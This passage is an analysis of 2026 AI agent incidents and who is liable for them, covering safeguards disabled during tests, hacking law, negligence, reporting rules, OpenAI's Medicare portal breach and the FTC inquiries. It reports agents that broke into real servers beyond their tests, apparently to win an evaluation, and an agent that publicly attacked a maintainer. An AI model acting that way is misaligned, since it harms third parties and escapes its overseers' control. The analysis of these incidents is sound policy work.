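The clearest common cause in the summer's incidents was a deliberate decision to test without some safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all switched off cyber classifiers, and OpenAI had also left out its product prompts and auto-review. A product can therefore have several layers of safeguards on paper, none of which is active during a test. Anthropic acknowledged that its cyber tests had largely relied on one layer, the environment's configuration, which then failed.

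Testers can't switch the classifiers back on, because that would block the exercise. They need other layers that don't interfere with the measurement, such as Anthropic's new monitor, which lets a model hack its assigned target but intervenes when the model tries to leave the test environment.

Finding a shared weakness takes a separate investigation into why each safeguard failed and whether the reasons were the same. Defense in depth can make it less urgent to decide whether misalignment or a mistake caused an incident, but a developer that stops investigating will not know how many of its safeguards are independent.

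### What the extra safeguards cost

Safeguards have drawbacks and can interfere with each other, so using all of them isn't an easy choice. In July, the safety filters of commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to GLM 5.2 instead. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days.

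Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen credentials in the logs also never left its systems. The company advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves checked and ready before an attack. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Forrester finds it ironic that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the attacking models while the defenders ran into strict ones. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage" (CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*). Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, argued in the same article that AI companies should keep their safeguards and control who gets which capabilities. OpenAI gave Hugging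 Face trusted access, which fits that advice, but only after the attack. A defender who has to apply for access during an emergency may get it too late.

Layers can also weaken one another. Claude Cowork runs an agent's code inside a virtual machine so that the code can reach only the files a user has shared. Business customers asked why their own security software couldn't see inside it, and the reason was that the isolation kept that software out too. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

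Human approval has a similar weakness when developers rely on it too heavily. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky action. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as requests increased. In this case another layer helped, because running the agent in a sandbox reduced requests by 84 percent.

A developer can't do everything at once, so it has to choose an order. After the July incidents, Anthropic put containment and monitoring first. This order was sensible because these safeguards work for several causes and take effect sooner than retraining. They also give investigators time, so the developer may know whether the model was misaligned before it has to decide how to change its training. Anthropic noted that containment and monitoring do not address why a model acted as it did.

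Later, the developer has to decide which of the emergency measures to keep. Suppose the wholesaler bought both safeguards and now wants to save money. If the agent's training was the cause, ending the extra checks on employees lowers the wholesaler's protection only from 82 to 80 percent, while going back to the old version of the agent lowers it to 10 percent. If the employee was the cause, the figures are reversed. A wholesaler that never investigated would have to keep paying for both safeguards or risk dropping the one that provided most of the protection.

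## Does the diagnosis decide who is held accountable?

A victim seeking compensation or a prosecutor considering charges has to name a responsible person or company, and the diagnosis affects whom they can name. Keeping every safeguard may prevent another breach, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for one that has already happened.

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to test how well its model can hack. The target is supposed to be a fictional company, but the model reaches the internet, finds a password that a real supplier's technician left exposed, and copies a price list from the supplier's server. The supplier spends $1 million investigating the breach and rebuilding its systems. Blame could fall on the developer, the contractor, the supplier or an attacker, if there was one.

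### When a person intended the break-in

Perhaps an employee of the contractor secretly rewrote the task to target the supplier, because a competitor had offered money for the supplier's prices. This is misuse, the case that existing law handles best. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. The employee did that, using a model as the tool. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a federal appeals court ruling that an AI agent can't violate this law, although the person behind it might.

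If the supplier also sued the developer, the developer would blame the employee. Courts often hold that a careless defendant isn't liable for harm caused by a stranger's deliberate crime. But the defendant is usually still liable if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable for a burglary, because locks are meant to prevent burglary. A diagnosis of misuse therefore doesn't clear a developer that neglected a foreseeable kind of misuse. Anthropic regularly publishes accounts of how criminals use Claude, so it would struggle to call a similar attack unforeseeable. Unfortunately, a company that published nothing might find that argument easier to make.

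Two senior US officials have been more protective of developers in misuse cases. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, but that it can't punish someone who made a model lawfully before a criminal altered it (Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026)). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view in 2024 when he dissented from the agency's decision to penalize Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the tool's users, not Rytr, would be the ones deceiving people.

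### When nobody intended it

If nobody altered the task, the model may have recognized that the server belonged to a real company and broken in anyway, which is misalignment, or it may have believed a prompt saying that every machine was simulated, which is a mistake. The CFAA has the same gap in both cases, because no human meant to access the supplier's server. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to change the law. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made much the same point to a Senate subcommittee.

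Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around the gap. One CFAA provision covers recklessly causing damage, and it might apply to a company that disables a model's guardrails while leaving the model connected to a network. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but not over negligently designed software, which is how a developer would probably describe a claim about faulty training.

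The supplier's more natural claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. A well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose checking the sandbox for internet access costs $20,000. If a reasonable developer would have put the chance of a $1 million breach at 1 percent, the expected harm was $10,000, and skipping the check was defensible. At 5 percent, the expected harm was $50,000, and skipping it was negligent. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why the incidents of 2026 matter for later cases. They raised the probability that a reasonable developer should assume, so an omission that was excusable in the spring may be negligent by winter. Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to businesses, already describes hacking by agents as a foreseeable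 legal exposure.

The diagnosis affects how hard negligence is to prove. If the supplier blames an open network connection, it can call an engineer to testify that competent testers check for one. If it blames the model's dispositions, it has to show what reasonable training would have looked like. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that developers themselves can't verify whether a model is aligned, and that they hold most of the evidence. He thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing its models' safeguards, but he is not sure it would succeed, because testing a less restricted model also has benefits.

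According to Weil, OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee carefully. The rule is vicarious liability, which makes employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. It doesn't apply to AI systems, because they are not employees or legal persons.

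If lawmakers extended employers' vicarious liability to AI systems, a developer's liability would depend on the type of misalignment. Weil compares a nightclub's liability for a bouncer who is too rough at the door with its lack of liability for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. A model that breaks the law to complete its assigned task resembles the first bouncer, while one that pursues a goal of its own resembles the second. The developer could therefore escape liability for the second kind of misalignment, even though it is more alarming than the first, for which the developer would be liable.

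Weil placed the Hugging Face attack in the first group because the models were trying to get a top score on OpenAI's test. He wrote this in July, before outside investigators found that some agents had given up their own chances of success to gather information for the other agents. A court would have to decide whether those agents were still doing the assigned task, and the evidence on why the agents acted as they did is weak.

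Product liability would depend on whether the model itself was defective. A manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective design even if the victim can't show which employee was careless. Misalignment looks like a design defect, since every copy of the model shares it, whereas a false prompt or an open network looks more like faulty use of a sound product. But US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Product liability also fits the supplier's case poorly, because the developer was testing the model rather than selling it, and the supplier lost money rather than suffering an injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so the supplier could not.

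Weil's proposal would make the diagnosis much less important. He wants rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who are liable for the damage an animal does however carefully they kept it. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies might resemble a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. Nelson's comparison still depends on the owner's carelessness, but under Weil's rules the supplier would not have to prove that the developer was careless or explain what caused the incident. The drawback is that a developer would be liable even when it had done everything a reasonable company could, which might discourage useful safety tests along with careless ones.

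### When several parties were careless

Several parties can also share the fault for negligence. In most US states, a court reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. Suppose a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the contractor for the open network and 20 percent to the supplier for the exposed password. The supplier can then recover at most $800,000 of its $1 million loss. Evidence that the model had correctly classified the server as real might shift some of the contractor's share to the developer, since the contractor did not train the model. Evidence that the developer's prompt had caused the model to misclassify the server could have the same effect, even though the diagnosis would be the opposite.

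The real cases had similar mixtures of fault. According to SoylentNews (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an access point that let anyone on the internet run code. A customer of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, had left it open. Modal stressed that nobody had compromised its platform. A contract can settle in advance which company pays for a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular. If it does, the diagnosis matters mainly to people outside the two companies.

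Sometimes nobody can be held responsible, whatever the diagnosis. AI Investigations, an open collection of case files and guidance, describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after the maintainer rejected its code. Investigators never reliably identified who was running the agent. A record linking the agent to an owner would have helped the maintainer more than a theory about why the agent did it.

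### What developers have to report

A reporting law can apply before anyone proves fault. The main question is whether the duty to report depends on an incident's cause or its outcome.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from specified kinds of conduct. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

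Whether a disaster is reportable can still depend on its cause. The conduct specified in the law includes a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight". If a campaign like GTG-1002 caused $1 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the law didn't apply because humans had approved the main steps. The same damage from an unsupervised agent would clearly be reportable.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

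In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and binds the companies that sign it. AI Investigations gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 73 in a summary last reviewed in June 2026, although the European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

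| Rules | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Root cause required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Mostly specified causes combined with serious harm; some deception without harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | The same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
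| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Outcome, such as death, serious harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate, by no set method |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it and have models with systemic risk | Outcome, including serious cybersecurity breaches and theft of weights | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, but it can follow the first report |

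Neither state asks developers for a root cause. A report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. This is sensible for a first report, given that Anthropic revised its diagnosis after six weeks. But both states allow but do not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more, so a mistaken early explanation can stay on file. Both also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest but wrong diagnosis would probably fall within that exception.

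SB 53's reporting thresholds exclude most of what happened in 2026. The publicly known break-ins killed and injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so a developer had no duty under the law to report them unless it decided that an agent had deceived it in a sufficiently dangerous way. Even the theft of a model's weights isn't reportable if nobody gets hurt. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider definition that also covers a theft that damages property. The section protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers or violations, which gives the state a possible source of information besides the company.

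The RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims can't sue under the act. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply to failures to report, misleading statements and broken safety commitments, whether or not a model was misaligned.

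### Why security incidents need different reports

The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents mainly covers harm. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that reports should also cover the cause when an attacker is involved, because other people might repeat the attack. Defenders need to know which flaw the attacker used, how easy it is to exploit, and which other products share it.

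The cause also affects when a flaw should be disclosed. Publishing it helps defenders if attackers already know about it, but if few people know, it may be better to keep it secret until developers can fix it. Ordinary safety incidents don't raise this problem. The post gives the example of lettuce, which can kill people without anyone attacking the food supply. It recommends either adding security questions to the common form or handling security incidents separately, with a clear way to move a case from one process to the other.

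The post's table treats security incidents as intentional acts by an attacker and other incidents as accidental. The Hugging Face attack had no human attacker, but AI agents exploited previously unknown flaws that criminals could also have used. Whether a report needs security details should therefore depend on whether someone could repeat the attack, not on whether a human intended it.

### The Medicare breach

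OpenAI reported its agent's break-in to an Australian government website as if it were an ordinary software flaw. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

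OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. That was 29 days after recording the incident and 83 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed an address the agency keeps for public tips about security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. When Anthropic discovered its own break-ins in July, it contacted the affected organizations within three days, although the first break-in had happened months earlier.

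OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Checking is reasonable, but even before it understood why, OpenAI could have told the agency that an unauthorized visitor had been on its server.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept ‘no’ for an answer" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), but his main complaints were that OpenAI had waited too long and used the wrong channel. Ministers called the impact minor, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government also wanted to know why its own systems had missed the breach.

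Nobody faced charges. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, but the federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent gained access without breaking any current law. OpenAI had found the breach while searching for what it called misaligned activity, and it said its models "took actions we did not intend". In saying this, OpenAI acknowledged a fault in the models and denied the human intent on which hacking laws usually depend.

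The government is trying to make that denial less useful. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offense. A company would commit this offense if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. Prosecutors would not have to show that the model or anyone at the company wanted the harm. The diagnosis would still affect which steps counted as reasonable.

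### The FTC's inquiries

US regulators have so far relied on consumer protection law. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed both companies in October for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the group that investigates such incidents for both companies. Fewer outside investigators may want the work if they come to expect legal demands after each case.

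The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, it is examining whether the companies took reasonable precautions and whether they made misleading safety claims. A deception case would compare what a company promised with what it did. If the company advertised constant monitoring but did none, the promise would be false whether the agent was misaligned or confused. An unfairness case depends more on harm, and Ferguson argued in the Rytr dissent that it requires proof of substantial injury that victims could not avoid.

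Ferguson also objects to one of the diagnoses, saying in September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as tools that "break loose" with desires of their own, and that audit trails had shown them carrying out instructions (CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*). This is wrong about the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI never told its agents to attack another company. His legal point is stronger, since OpenAI can be responsible for how it set up the test even if the agents did something it never asked for.

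His positions on Rytr and on agents are compatible, because in both he looks for whoever gave the instruction. That is usually the customer in a misuse case and the company in its own test. Under his approach, it therefore matters a good deal whether the cause was misuse, but very little whether it was misalignment or a mistake. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are still debating whether to use the CFAA, FTC rules or new legislation, and that existing law may offer no clear answer.

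### The company usually names the cause first

The developer has the logs and the model, so its explanation usually appears first. Each diagnosis has advantages for the developer. Blaming misuse directs attention to a criminal. Blaming a security failure suggests that the product is sound and only its setup was wrong, and a contractor may be responsible for part of that setup. Calling the incident a mistake suggests that the model did not intend harm.

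Protecting a company's reputation and defending it in court can favor different diagnoses. Blaming a security failure is good for a model's reputation, but it lets a plaintiff argue simply that someone forgot a check. Misalignment is worse for sales, yet a developer can call it an unsolved scientific problem that no reasonable company could have prevented. A company worried about customers would therefore lean toward blaming security, while one worried about a lawsuit might lean toward blaming misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up acknowledging security failures and misalignment, which a purely self-serving company would not do. But they did so under heavy public scrutiny, so their example is weak evidence of what companies that attract less attention would do.

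The choice of words can shift blame even without a false statement. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing catastrophic risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable even when developers ignored an obvious risk, and so relieves them of responsibility, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. He thinks it is more likely that somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, which neither word describes.

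Several replies dispute what "accident" implies. The researcher John Wentworth associates the word with obvious risks that nobody reduced, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He thinks Krueger's preferred term, "structural" risk, suggests more strongly than "accident" that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the term. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, mentions the official commission that assigned plenty of blame for the accident at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant.

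The replies are right that a word can't absolve anyone by itself. But Krueger mainly objected to the division into two categories, and he has the better case there. The developer and contractor in the invented test wanted no harm and may still have been reckless, and a form that offered only "accident" and "misuse" would hide that. Rob Bensinger, also replying to Krueger, warned against simply substituting a word like "recklessness", because developers would examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless and stop looking at the AI's properties. An incident report can avoid both problems by describing what the model did separately from what people knew and which precautions they skipped.

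### Blameless review

In its first account of its break-ins, Anthropic said it would plan its repairs as if it alone were responsible, although its contractor had shared in the error. It cited a "blameless postmortem culture". A blameless postmortem is a review, common in software companies, in which staff explain what went wrong without fear of punishment. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for ways to change the system.

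People are more likely to disclose what a good diagnosis requires if they won't be fired for it. The engineer who told colleagues that there was no need to stop OpenAI's evaluation in June knows better than anyone why the alert looked harmless. If that engineer could be fired for explaining it, investigators may never learn the reason.

Similar reasoning applies to companies, because victims often don't notice an agent's break-in. Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic reached had detected one, nor had Services Australia. Suppose a breach carries a $3 million fine and there is a 30 percent chance that outsiders will discover it if the company stays silent. Staying silent then costs an average of $900,000, while reporting costs the full $3 million. To make reporting cheaper, a regulator could lower the fine for companies that report promptly to less than $900,000, or raise the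 fine for concealment above $10 million. Australia plans to give those who report promptly some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. Pilots in the United States have long been able to avoid penalties for many unintentional violations by reporting them within ten days.

Blamelessness is only a rule for questioning employees, and a company can't use it to excuse itself to the people it harmed. The supplier in the invented test still has a $1 million bill. Confidentiality can also weaken accountability. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymized summaries. This may make companies more candid with officials, but it leaves victims and customers unable to tell which company was careless.

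Regulators can reduce the conflict by protecting an honest account of the cause while leaving the company liable for the harm. The rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits works roughly this way, because victims can still sue on other evidence. Under a similar rule, the developer could tell investigators that its model had recognized the supplier's server as real, and the supplier could still seek its $1 million by proving that nobody had checked the network. The rule would work less well for a claim about the model's training, because the supplier would need the same logs and experiments that the developer had shared in confidence.
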